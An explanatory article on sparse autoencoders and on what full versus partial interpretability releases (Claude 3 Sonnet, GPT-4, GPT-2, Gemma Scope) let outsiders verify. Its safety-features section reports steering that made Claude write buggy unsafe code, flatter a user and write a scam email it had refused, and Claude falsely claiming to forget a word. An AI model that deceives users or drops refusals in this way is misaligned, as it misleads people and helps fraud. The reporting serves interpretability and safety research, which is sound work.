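# Full interpretability releases on open models compared with partial releases on closed models

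## What an interpretability study can release, and what each item lets others check

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Its claims are about patterns of numbers inside the model that are associated with concepts such as a bridge, a programming error or flattery. These patterns aren't visible in a chat, so testing a claim about them requires some of the material the researchers worked with. Researchers differ a great deal in how much of that material they publish.

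What a study can release depends largely on who controls the model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, where outsiders send text and get text back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a report on outside inspection of AI companies, calls this black-box access and describes it as typical of current third-party evaluations. Researchers who study an open-weight model can make a full release, which includes everything an outsider needs to rerun and extend the work. A partial release is a paper with some supporting material, such as a website of examples, but not enough to rerun the study.

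### Activations, features and steering

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers, often thousands long. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. Both parts read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their results to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's paper on its open interpretability tools, describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers pass information to all later ones, which makes it a natural place to measure.

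The single numbers in an activation rarely mean anything by themselves. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of its closed model Claude 3 Sonnet, start from two hypotheses about why. One is that models represent concepts as directions, meaning fixed proportions across many numbers at once. The other, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model packs in more concepts than it has numbers by using directions that are almost, though not quite, perpendicular. A feature is one such direction, as recovered by a trained tool. (Some papers say "latent".)

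If a direction represents a concept, changing an activation along it should change what the model writes. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations, or removing one, and letting the later layers run as usual. When Templeton and colleagues set a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. To run this causal test, researchers must be able to change the model's activations as well as read them.

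### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f(x)$, and the decoder turns those strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

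Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. There are many more features than numbers in $x$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity constraint, weighted by $\lambda$. Research groups choose $S$ differently. Templeton and colleagues penalise the total strength of the active features, while Lieberum and colleagues penalise how many are active. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and the small open model GPT-2, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), instead uses TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest strengths.

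In a toy example, each activation has two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder computes each feature's strength as the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, with zero offset, and keeps only the largest strength.

For the activation (4, 3), the strengths are 4 for A, 3 for B and 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 for C. The encoder can keep only one feature, so it keeps C, the strongest. The decoder returns 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), and the squared error is 1.12² + 0.84² = 1.96. Combining 4 of A with 3 of B would reproduce the activation exactly, but that takes two features. Steering with C at strength 2 would change (4, 3) to (5.2, 4.6).

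The standard score for reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, so a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. We can extend the toy case with a second activation, (0, 5), which feature B reproduces exactly. The average of the two activations is (2, 4), and guessing it gives a squared error of 5 for each activation, or 10 in total. The autoencoder's total squared error is 1.96, so it explains 1 − 1.96/10, or about 80%, of the variance. Templeton and colleagues reported at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

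A high score can still mislead, because in some models a few very large values put nearly all the variance along a single direction. An autoencoder that reproduces this direction well will score close to 1, however poorly it reproduces the rest. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Calculating the second figure requires the activations, so a reader who has only the published score can't do it.

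A transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder, takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few features (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). Researchers can trace a computation through the transcoder when the MLP itself would be too complicated to follow directly.

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* from a stand-in model in which transcoders replace the MLPs, so they test each graph by altering features in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph.

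### The items, one by one

| Item | What it lets an outsider check |
|---|---|
| Model weights | What the model outputs, and what its activations are, on any text |
| Trained autoencoders | Whether the very features named in a study behave as reported (given the model) |
| Training code | Whether the researchers ran the method they describe, and whether a new run finds similar features |
| Activation data | Reconstruction scores, on the recorded text only |
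| Prompts and scoring scripts | Whether the reported numbers follow from the model's outputs |
| Precomputed examples for every feature | What share of all features looks intelligible |
| Browser of selected features | Whether the authors' labels fit the examples on display |

Model weights and trained autoencoders are most useful when released together. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the weights of each feature in 13 openly released transcoders with those of individual neurons in the MLP that the transcoder imitates. In late layers, a substantial fraction of the active features were near-copies of single neurons, which researchers could already inspect without a transcoder. The comparison requires both sets of weights, so it could not have been done from published examples alone.

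Suppose instead that a developer published an autoencoder for a closed model but not the model itself. The encoder needs the model's activations $x$ as input, but an outsider using the chatbot sees only its replies, so they can't run the encoder. They can't steer the model either, because steering requires adding a direction to those activations. Activations from another model won't work because the lists may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, each model learns its own coordinates during training. The outsider can do little more than work out which directions lie close together, and can't tell from the numbers what any of them represents.

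To use a published autoencoder, outsiders also need access to the model's activations, which a developer can provide without making the weights public. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a middle level, grey-box access, at which a developer lets outside evaluators see some internal states. Full, or white-box, access covers all activations and the ability to retrain the model. Either level would let those who have it use the autoencoder.

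Training code is less useful for checking a study than it looks, because running it again does not produce the same autoencoder. Delisle and Tan cite Paulo and Belrose, who trained autoencoders on the same model and data from different random starting points and found that only about 30% of the features recurred. The most important features can recur even less often. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions suffered without them, and on average 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run. The rate depends on the model, and in two Gemma 2 models 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred. Still, if a paper's claim depends on one numbered feature, an outsider with only the training code may be unable to reproduce that feature.

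Getting released code to run can take a lot of work. *ReproBridge* (2026) lists the usual problems as incompatible software versions, a broken data loader, and no indication of which configuration the authors meant. When the researchers gave four AI coding agents packages with set-up instructions, launch scripts and a guide, the agents' success rates rose by 5.5 to 23.2 percentage points.

Activation data take up a lot of storage. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (some 20,000 terabytes) while training their autoencoders, because storing activations cost less than computing them again. Outsiders have little need for a copy if the model is open-weight, since they can run the model to regenerate the activations. For a closed model, even a small sample would be valuable. With the autoencoder and the matching text, outsiders could check which features were active at each point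 in the text, though they still could not test their own sentences or steer the model.

Prompts and scoring scripts let others rerun a study and find problems that the report doesn't show. For *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reviews interpretability research by running the code, and tried it on 30 projects. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. In one, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The original figure came from a subset of the examples, which readers couldn't have known from the report alone. When the researchers stopped the agent from running code, its agreement with human experts fell from above 80% to about 45%.

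AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects, and a project failed an item if any of three reviewing runs marked it as failed, so the 90% is not an estimate for published papers.

Precomputed examples are lists of the texts on which each feature was most active, often with an automatic label. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts them for many open-weight models. Its founder reported that the downloadable data covered more than 60 million features and 3 billion recorded activations (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). With examples for every feature, an outsider can judge a random sample of features, including ones that no paper mentions.

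Such lists contain the texts on which a feature was active but omit those on which it should have been active and was not. Gao and colleagues recount a case in which a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the broader explanation "stop" earned a high score for interpretability. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how reliably features are active on relevant texts. For each of about 2,000 features of a Gemma autoencoder, they had a language model write ten new texts resembling the known examples, then ran those texts through Gemma. Of 1,347 features with top scores for interpretability, 82 were active on half the new texts or fewer.

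That is only 6%, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly four fifths of their original sample, mostly features that were too rare or depended on longer context. The choice of dataset also matters. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the top examples for a single neuron can suggest conflicting meanings when they come from different datasets.

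In a browser of selected features, somebody has picked the features as well as the texts. Templeton and colleagues say they chose their four opening features for their straightforward interpretations, and that the four are not representative. They illustrated each feature with examples from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly, and linked to larger random samples of text. Elsewhere, they scored 100 features drawn at random.

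A feature browser shows visitors only the features that have pages. The study's largest autoencoder had about 12 million features that were ever active. The browser could show the same 12,000 excellent pages whether one in a thousand of those features made sense or nine in ten did. To tell which is the case, outsiders need the full set of features or a random sample that they draw themselves.

Anyone with the model and the autoencoder can generate such pages, for example with *SAEDashboard*, an open tool based on Anthropic's own viewer, but nobody can reconstruct the autoencoder from the pages. Neuronpedia partly addresses this by running the models on its servers, so visitors can type any sentence and see whether a feature responds. A developer could in principle offer the same for a closed model without releasing the weights.

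### Recomputation and two kinds of replication

*New Report Examines Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (US National Academies, 2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data and code, and replicability as getting consistent results in a new study of the same question. For interpretability, replicability needs to be split into two cases, because a new study may use the original model or a different one.

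Take an invented claim: feature 7 of model M is active on flattery, and adding its direction makes M flatter the user.

Recomputation means running the study's scripts on M, with the same autoencoder and prompts, and checking whether they produce the same numbers. It catches coding mistakes and undocumented omissions, like the missing examples behind the 0.66, but not a poor choice of prompts, because it reuses the same prompts.

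In a replication on the same model, an outsider keeps M but changes another part of the study, for example by writing new examples of flattery or by training a new autoencoder and looking for a feature close to feature 7. If the effect disappears, it probably depended on the original texts or on chance in a single training run. This check requires access to M's activations but not to the original code.

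Replication on another model asks whether model N, trained separately, has a flattery feature with the same effect. Everything in it can be new.

When M is closed, outsiders can only replicate the study on another model. They can still send M the study's prompts and read the replies while the developer keeps that version running, but this tests M's behaviour, not feature 7. The checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, says that for closed models other researchers should have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results" (reprinted in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, 2025). Access can be restricted, for example to registered users. To check a claim about features, researchers would need access to the model's activations.

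Developers sometimes make a paired release, publishing a closed-model study together with the same kind of tool trained on open-weight models. Outsiders can then study an open-weight model, N, as an open proxy for the closed model, M. This gives them only indirect evidence about M. If N also has the flattery feature, the finding looks more general, but the numbers reported for M may still be wrong. If N lacks it, the original study may have been mistaken or the two models may differ, and outsiders cannot tell which without M's activations.

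## Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and GPT-2 in 2024: two closed-model studies and one open set of autoencoders

In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of sparse autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the company was then selling. OpenAI followed in June with a study of GPT-4. Earlier work had used much smaller models. Anthropic's previous study, eight months before, had used a one-layer transformer, and Templeton and colleagues recall that a major concern at the time was whether the method would scale. Both companies found interpretable features in their large models. Outsiders can't rerun either study because both models are closed. But OpenAI also trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019, and released them in full.

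### The Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders

Templeton and colleagues studied the production version of Claude 3 Sonnet, after its training as an assistant. They trained autoencoders on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so training autoencoders on it takes less compute. They also chose it because a model may spread one feature over several layers, and the residual stream combines the parts from all the layers up to that point.

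The researchers trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active. About 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

The training text resembled Claude's pretraining data but contained no images and no conversations in the format Claude uses with customers. Even so, many features responded to images. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on pictures of the bridge and on the first sentence of its Wikipedia article in several languages.

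One of the most thorough case studies by Templeton and colleagues concerns a feature for errors in computer code. They found it using a short Python function in which "right" was mistyped as "rihgt", and the feature was active on the misspelled name. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was neither specific to Python nor a general detector of typos. Division by zero and invalid inputs also activated it. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of coding errors, though they suspect that other features do too.

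To see whether the feature also affects what Claude writes, they clamped it, which means holding it at a chosen strength $c$ whatever its natural strength $f_i(x)$ would be. If $d_i$ is the feature's direction, the new activation is

$$x' = x + \bigl(c - f_i(x)\bigr)\,d_i$$

The rest of the activation is unchanged, including the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. With the feature at three times its usual maximum, Claude produced an error message for code that had no error. With the feature at minus five times the maximum, Claude ignored a real bug and gave the result that correct code would have produced. When the prompt ended with a marker for a new line of code, Claude rewrote the function without the bug, although this depended on the details of the prompt.

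Features can also show the intermediate steps of a computation. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set each active feature to zero in turn, to see how much the answer "Sacramento" depended on it. The five features with the largest effects were about Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, so a short list of the most active features would have missed it. They call this a somewhat cherry-picked example. On some other prompts, the important features mostly described the input or the output and showed no intermediate steps.

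As a broader check, Anthropic's researchers compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, wrote an explanation of each and then used it to predict activity on new text. The predictions were significantly better for the features. Most features also differed from individual neurons, since for 82% of those tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. These two results are better evidence about the method than the case studies are, because nobody picked the features by hand.

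The set of features was far from complete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it appeared in the training text. As a rule of thumb, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs an autoencoder with about a billion live features. Claude may still have a concept that has no feature of its own in a smaller autoencoder, since several broader features together may represent it.

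### Features related to safety

The study drew attention mainly for features that might be relevant to AI safety. Templeton and colleagues found features for security flaws in code, hidden backdoors, bias, flattery, deception, power-seeking, fraud and biological weapons, and used several of them to steer the model.

When the researchers clamped the unsafe code feature at five times its maximum, Claude wrote a program with a memory buffer one byte too short. Claude would normally politely correct a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", but with the flattery feature at five times its maximum, it called the user "an unmatched genius". Claude refused to write an email asking someone to send money, but wrote one with the scam email feature at ten times its maximum.

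In another experiment, a user asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude, without any steering, claimed to have done so, although a transformer can't delete a word from its context. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers raised this feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not really forget it. Raising a feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect.

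These experiments show that the features can change Claude's behaviour. They are weaker evidence about what the features do in ordinary use, because most of them set a feature well above the highest strength the researchers had seen occur naturally. Templeton and colleagues point out that a model trained on many stories of betrayal and killer robots should be expected to represent such things, and that knowing about lies differs from lying. They also say that the work does not show that any of the features are useful for safety.

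They compared features with a simpler method in a few cases. They took the same handful of examples that had helped them find a feature, subtracted the activations on unrelated text from those on relevant text, and steered with the difference. In most cases this failed to change Claude's behaviour as intended, even where the feature had worked. The simpler method might have done better with more examples, so the result favours autoencoders only when examples are scarce.

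The hardest problem described in "Scaling Monosemanticity", Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, is that nobody knows what the correct set of features would be. The autoencoders are trained to produce accurate and sparse reconstructions, which are only a stand-in for interpretability. The researchers think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

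### What Anthropic published and withheld

Anthropic published the paper with an interactive browser where readers could see texts that activated each feature and explore maps of related features. The example texts came from two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, not from Anthropic's own training data. The paper also gives the training formula, the numbers of features and the weight on sparsity, which is enough to try a similar method on another model.

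Anthropic did not release Claude's weights, the autoencoders or the training code. Templeton and colleagues describe the model as proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". For the same reasons, they did not report its size, left the units off certain plots and used a simplified tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Readers therefore can't work out how large the autoencoders were relative to the model, which makes it harder to judge whether a similar effort on an open model was comparable.

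Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announced a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet, with the Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, that the public could try for 24 hours. Willison wrote about the demonstration in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*. When he asked the model for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included instructions for pouring chocolate over the bridge.

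Unlike the feature browser, the demonstration let people test a steering claim about a closed model with their own prompts. But Anthropic had chosen the feature and its strength, and visitors could see only the replies. A hidden instruction to keep mentioning the bridge might have produced similar replies, and visitors could not rule that out from the chat.

### OpenAI's TopK autoencoder

Gao and colleagues wanted a method that would train reliably at very large sizes, and they began by changing how the autoencoder chooses its features. The penalty in Anthropic's loss keeps most features at zero, but it also makes the active ones too weak. Suppose that an activation contains one feature at strength $a$, and the autoencoder reports strength $f$. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the loss is

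$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

This is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. If the true strength is 4 and $\lambda$ is 1, the best value of $f$ is 3.5. Templeton and colleagues list this effect, known as shrinkage, among the limitations of their autoencoders.

A TopK autoencoder needs no such penalty. It processes each activation in four steps:

1. It subtracts a learned offset, $b_{\text{pre}}$, from the activation.
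2. It multiplies the result by the encoder matrix, which gives one score for each feature.
3. It keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets all the others to zero.
4. It multiplies the remaining scores by the decoder matrix and adds the offset back.

In symbols:

$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

If $k$ is 2 and the scores are 0.3, 2.1, 1.7 and 0.9, the third step leaves 0, 2.1, 1.7 and 0. The main loss is just the reconstruction error, so nothing pushes the two remaining scores toward zero. Researchers also set the number of active features directly, whereas a penalty has to be tuned until it gives roughly the number they want. But every token gets exactly $k$ features, however simple or complicated it is, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not ideal.

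With the same number of active features, TopK autoencoders reconstructed activations better than the standard penalised design. Replacing the real activations with TopK reconstructions also damaged the model's predictions less. The researchers saw this effect on predictions in both GPT-2 small and GPT-4, but were less confident about the GPT-4 runs.

### Keeping features alive

TopK alone does not prevent dead features. A feature whose score never reaches the top $k$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training on the main loss does not adjust it. In tests on GPT-2 small, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures.

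Gao and colleagues used two methods, the first of which concerns how training starts. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. They started training with the two directions parallel, so that each feature initially responded to the same pattern it added.

The second is an extra term in the loss. The live features' reconstruction leaves an error, $e = x - \hat{x}$. The autoencoder then approximates this error using the dead features with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and the loss includes the error of this second reconstruction with a weight of typically 1/32. This lets training adjust dead features toward what the live ones miss. The extra term increased training compute by about 10%.

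OpenAI's largest autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million features, of which only 7% were dead. That leaves roughly 15 million live features, more than the 12 million in Anthropic's autoencoder of twice the size, though not necessarily more interpretable ones.

### Scaling laws

Anthropic had used a scaling law, a formula that predicts how performance changes with size or computing power, to decide how long to train its largest autoencoder. Gao and colleagues studied scaling laws in more detail, using GPT-2 small, GPT-4 and a series of smaller unreleased models that share GPT-4's architecture.

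For GPT-4 autoencoders with $n$ features, $k$ of them active, they fitted this formula to the error that remains once training stops helping:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}$$

The error $L$ is 1 minus the fraction of variance explained. With 32 active features, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for an autoencoder with 131,000 features and 0.36 for one with a million. Having eight times as many features therefore raises the variance explained from about 58% to 64%.

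The second term of the formula doesn't contain $n$, so enlarging the autoencoder doesn't reduce it. With 32 active features it is about 0.20, so the autoencoder would explain at most about 80% of the variance. The researchers had not expected a limit, since a large enough autoencoder can in principle reproduce anything. They guess that activations contain some unstructured noise, and that extra features reduce the resulting error so slowly that it looks permanent.

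Larger autoencoders also need more training tokens. The number grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of features, so eight times as many features take about 3.5 times as many tokens for GPT-2 small and 3.9 times as many for GPT-4. The trends in the two models were similar. But within the GPT-4 family, larger language models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and adding features reduced their error more slowly, so a forecast based on GPT-2 alone would have been too optimistic.

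OpenAI trained its 16-million-feature autoencoder on 40 billion tokens. It lacked the computing power to keep training until the error stopped falling, so the autoencoder is not part of the series used to derive the formula.

### Four ways to judge an autoencoder

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful features. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible activation its own feature and reconstruct it perfectly, but would explain nothing. They therefore used four other measures.

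**Effect on predictions.** When the researchers ran GPT-4 with the reconstructions of the 16-million-feature autoencoder in place of its real activations at one layer, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The more usual measure makes the same autoencoder look almost perfect. That measure compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

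$$\frac{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{loss with reconstruction}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{original loss}}$$

On this scale the autoencoder scored 98.2%. Replacing activations with zeros ruins a model's predictions so thoroughly that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. For example, using invented numbers, if the original loss is 2 and zeros raise it to 12, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.2 scores 98%, yet that rise of 0.2 could undo most of the benefit of a very expensive training run. The 10% figure is more informative, but calculating it requires knowing how GPT-4's loss fell as OpenAI spent more on training, so an outsider with only the autoencoder and GPT-4's activations could not have produced it.

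To test whether an autoencoder recovered the features they expected, the researchers assembled 61 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a text describes a living person or whether a product review is positive. For each task, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. On GPT-4, the scores improved as the autoencoder trained, although it was not trained on the tasks, and they beat the scores for individual numbers in the residual stream. The measure's weakness is that it rewards an autoencoder for finding concepts the researchers had thought of.

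**Simple explanations.** A good explanation should cover most of the cases where a feature is active (recall) and few of those where it isn't (precision). To measure both with little compute, the researchers used an automatic method that describes a feature as a set of short token patterns. It takes a text that activates the feature, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and checks which tokens in that ending can be replaced. For one GPT-2 feature, the resulting patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Features were easier to explain this way when the autoencoder had more of them and fewer were active at once. The method captures only simple patterns, so a feature for an abstract idea may get a low score even if a person would recognise it immediately.

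If a feature corresponds to a real part of the model's computation, removing it should change the predictions for only a few tokens. The researchers removed one feature at a time and recorded the changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. They then squared the sum of the absolute changes and divided it by the sum of the squared changes. The result is roughly the number of tokens the feature affects. For four tokens, changes of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give 1, and changes of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 4. In GPT-2 small, removing a feature affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the predictions, compared with 60% for removing a single number from the residual stream.

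More features generally improved all four measures. More active features per token made simple explanations harder to find, but helped with the 61 tasks and made the features' effects narrower. These gains reversed at 512 active features, which is close to the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 small activation.

### What an outsider could rerun

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced the release of a full suite of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, the code for using them, and a website showing texts on which GPT-2 and GPT-4 features were active. The code repository, OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024), includes the training code and has a licence that lets anyone reuse and modify its contents. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2024) offers versions with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, which visitors can search without installing anything.

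For GPT-4, OpenAI released only the viewer. The results in the paper therefore differ in how far others can check them:

| Result | Tested on GPT-2 small | Tested on GPT-4 | Could an outsider rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error falls predictably with more features | Yes | Yes | On GPT-2 |
| TopK harms predictions less than older designs | Yes | Yes, with less confidence | On GPT-2 |
| Few dead features with both countermeasures | Yes | Yes | On GPT-2 |
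| Features recover expected concepts | Yes | Yes | On GPT-2 |
| Simple explanations | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Narrow effects on predictions | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Steering | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Larger language models need larger autoencoders | No | Yes, across the GPT-4 family | No |
| Predictions equal to those from 10% of the computing power | No | Yes | No |

Gao and colleagues report a small steering result in GPT-2. They found a feature for profanity, and clamping it to negative values made the model swear much less. In the announcement, OpenAI said it still planned to test monitoring and steering in its frontier models. The paper's most detailed causal evidence thus comes from GPT-2.

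To rerun a result, an outsider would still have to write scripts for the four measures from the descriptions in the paper, because the repository's documentation lists the autoencoders, the training code and the viewer but no such scripts. Outsiders could not rerun any of the Claude study's results, even on a smaller model that Anthropic had used.

### What GPT-2 can and cannot show about GPT-4

The GPT-2 release is good evidence about the method because anyone can use it to check that TopK reconstructs activations better than a penalty does, or that the two countermeasures keep features alive. A rerun on GPT-2 would probably expose a coding mistake that had produced those gains, but it would be less likely to expose a problem specific to the GPT-4 runs, which used different settings. For instance, the researchers had to limit the size of the training updates to keep training stable for GPT-4,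 but not for GPT-2.

GPT-2's features are a poor guide to the quality of GPT-4's. When Gao and colleagues looked at random examples, most GPT-2 features seemed interpretable, but they report that a large fraction of random activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear meaning. A researcher who assumed that GPT-4's features were as interpretable as the released GPT-2 features would overestimate how well the method worked on GPT-4.

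The two models' features also differ. GPT-4 had features for the same concept in several languages and for technical ideas such as rings in algebra. The GPT-2 features that the researchers describe are simpler, such as text inside quotation marks or a break in a repeated pattern. GPT-2 was also never trained to be an assistant, so studying it can't show how GPT-4 represents a refusal or its own role in a conversation. Even for GPT-4, the study provides little evidence about long conversations, because the researchers used passages of only 64 tokens.

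Anthropic's and OpenAI's studies provide some independent support for each other. Using different designs and different models, both teams found that autoencoders with millions of features could extract recognisable concepts from a commercial model. This is replication on another model, in the sense used earlier, and it makes the general claim much more credible than either paper could alone. It does not confirm any particular number, such as the 10% figure for GPT-4 or the 60% of London boroughs for Claude.

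### Later releases

Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and the autoencoders are mainly of historical interest. GPT-2 small is still used as a test case, and Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* lists a new set of tools for it from November 2026. OpenAI's repository changed little after its release. A record from March 2025 shows that the code was last updated in July 2024 and that the repository had autoencoders for GPT-2 only. Google DeepMind released the next large open set of autoencoders, Gemma Scope, within months of the two 2024 studies. OpenAI returned to the method in 2025 with a study of GPT-4o. Anthropic moved toward publishing tools for open-weight models alongside its own research, first on circuit tracing and later on natural language autoencoders.

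## Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2: what Google DeepMind released

In July 2024, the month after OpenAI released its GPT-2 autoencoders, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a much larger set for its own Gemma 2 models. Lieberum and colleagues wanted to help researchers outside industry, most of whom can't afford to train a full set of autoencoders. They also noted that many studies of modern models had used proprietary models, which made the work hard for others to build on, and had usually examined a single layer. Gemma Scope covers every layer of two models, so researchers can follow a computation from one layer to the next. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models.

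### Gemma Scope for Gemma 2

Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B). In the 2B and 9B models, which have 26 and 42 layers, Google DeepMind trained autoencoders at three sites in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both. It used two widths at each site, which makes 408 autoencoders. Each comes in several versions with different numbers of active features, so the full count is over 2,000.

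The narrower autoencoders have about 16,000 features. The wider ones have about 65,000 in the 2B model and 131,000 in the 9B model, and a few layers also have autoencoders with about a million. The release covers only three layers of the 27B model and three layers of the chat version of the 9B model. The rest of the autoencoders are for base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants.

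The autoencoders have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and adapt them if they give credit, while Gemma 2 has its own licence. Google DeepMind also released a tutorial and Mishax, a software tool it had built for interpretability research. Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration and pages for the features.

The autoencoders choose their active features with a function called JumpReLU. Each feature $i$ has its own threshold $\theta_i$, which the autoencoder learns during training. If $z_i$ is the feature's score on a token, its strength is

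$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the scores are 0.3, 2.1, 1.7 and 0.9, as in the earlier TopK example, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 0.5, JumpReLU returns 0, 2.1, 0 and 0.9. It zeroes the third feature, which has a higher score than the fourth but is below its own threshold. TopK with $k = 2$ would keep the second and third features instead. JumpReLU also lets the number of active features vary from token to token, so a complicated token can have more than a simple one.

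The thresholds are hard to train because the loss penalises the number of active features, and a tiny change in a threshold usually leaves that number the same, so the penalty doesn't indicate which way to adjust it. Lieberum and colleagues used the scores very close to the threshold to estimate the effect of a change. They describe JumpReLU as a slight improvement on other designs in the balance between sparsity and reconstruction. In an earlier study of Gemma 2 9B, people rated features from JumpReLU, TopK and a third design as about equally interpretable.

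### Cost and quality of the first release

Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). In the announcement, Lieberum and colleagues also estimate that it took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute used to generate the 9B model's training labels. Each autoencoder trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in one layer of the 9B model fill about 100 tebibytes, which is why the activations took up 20 pebibytes in total.

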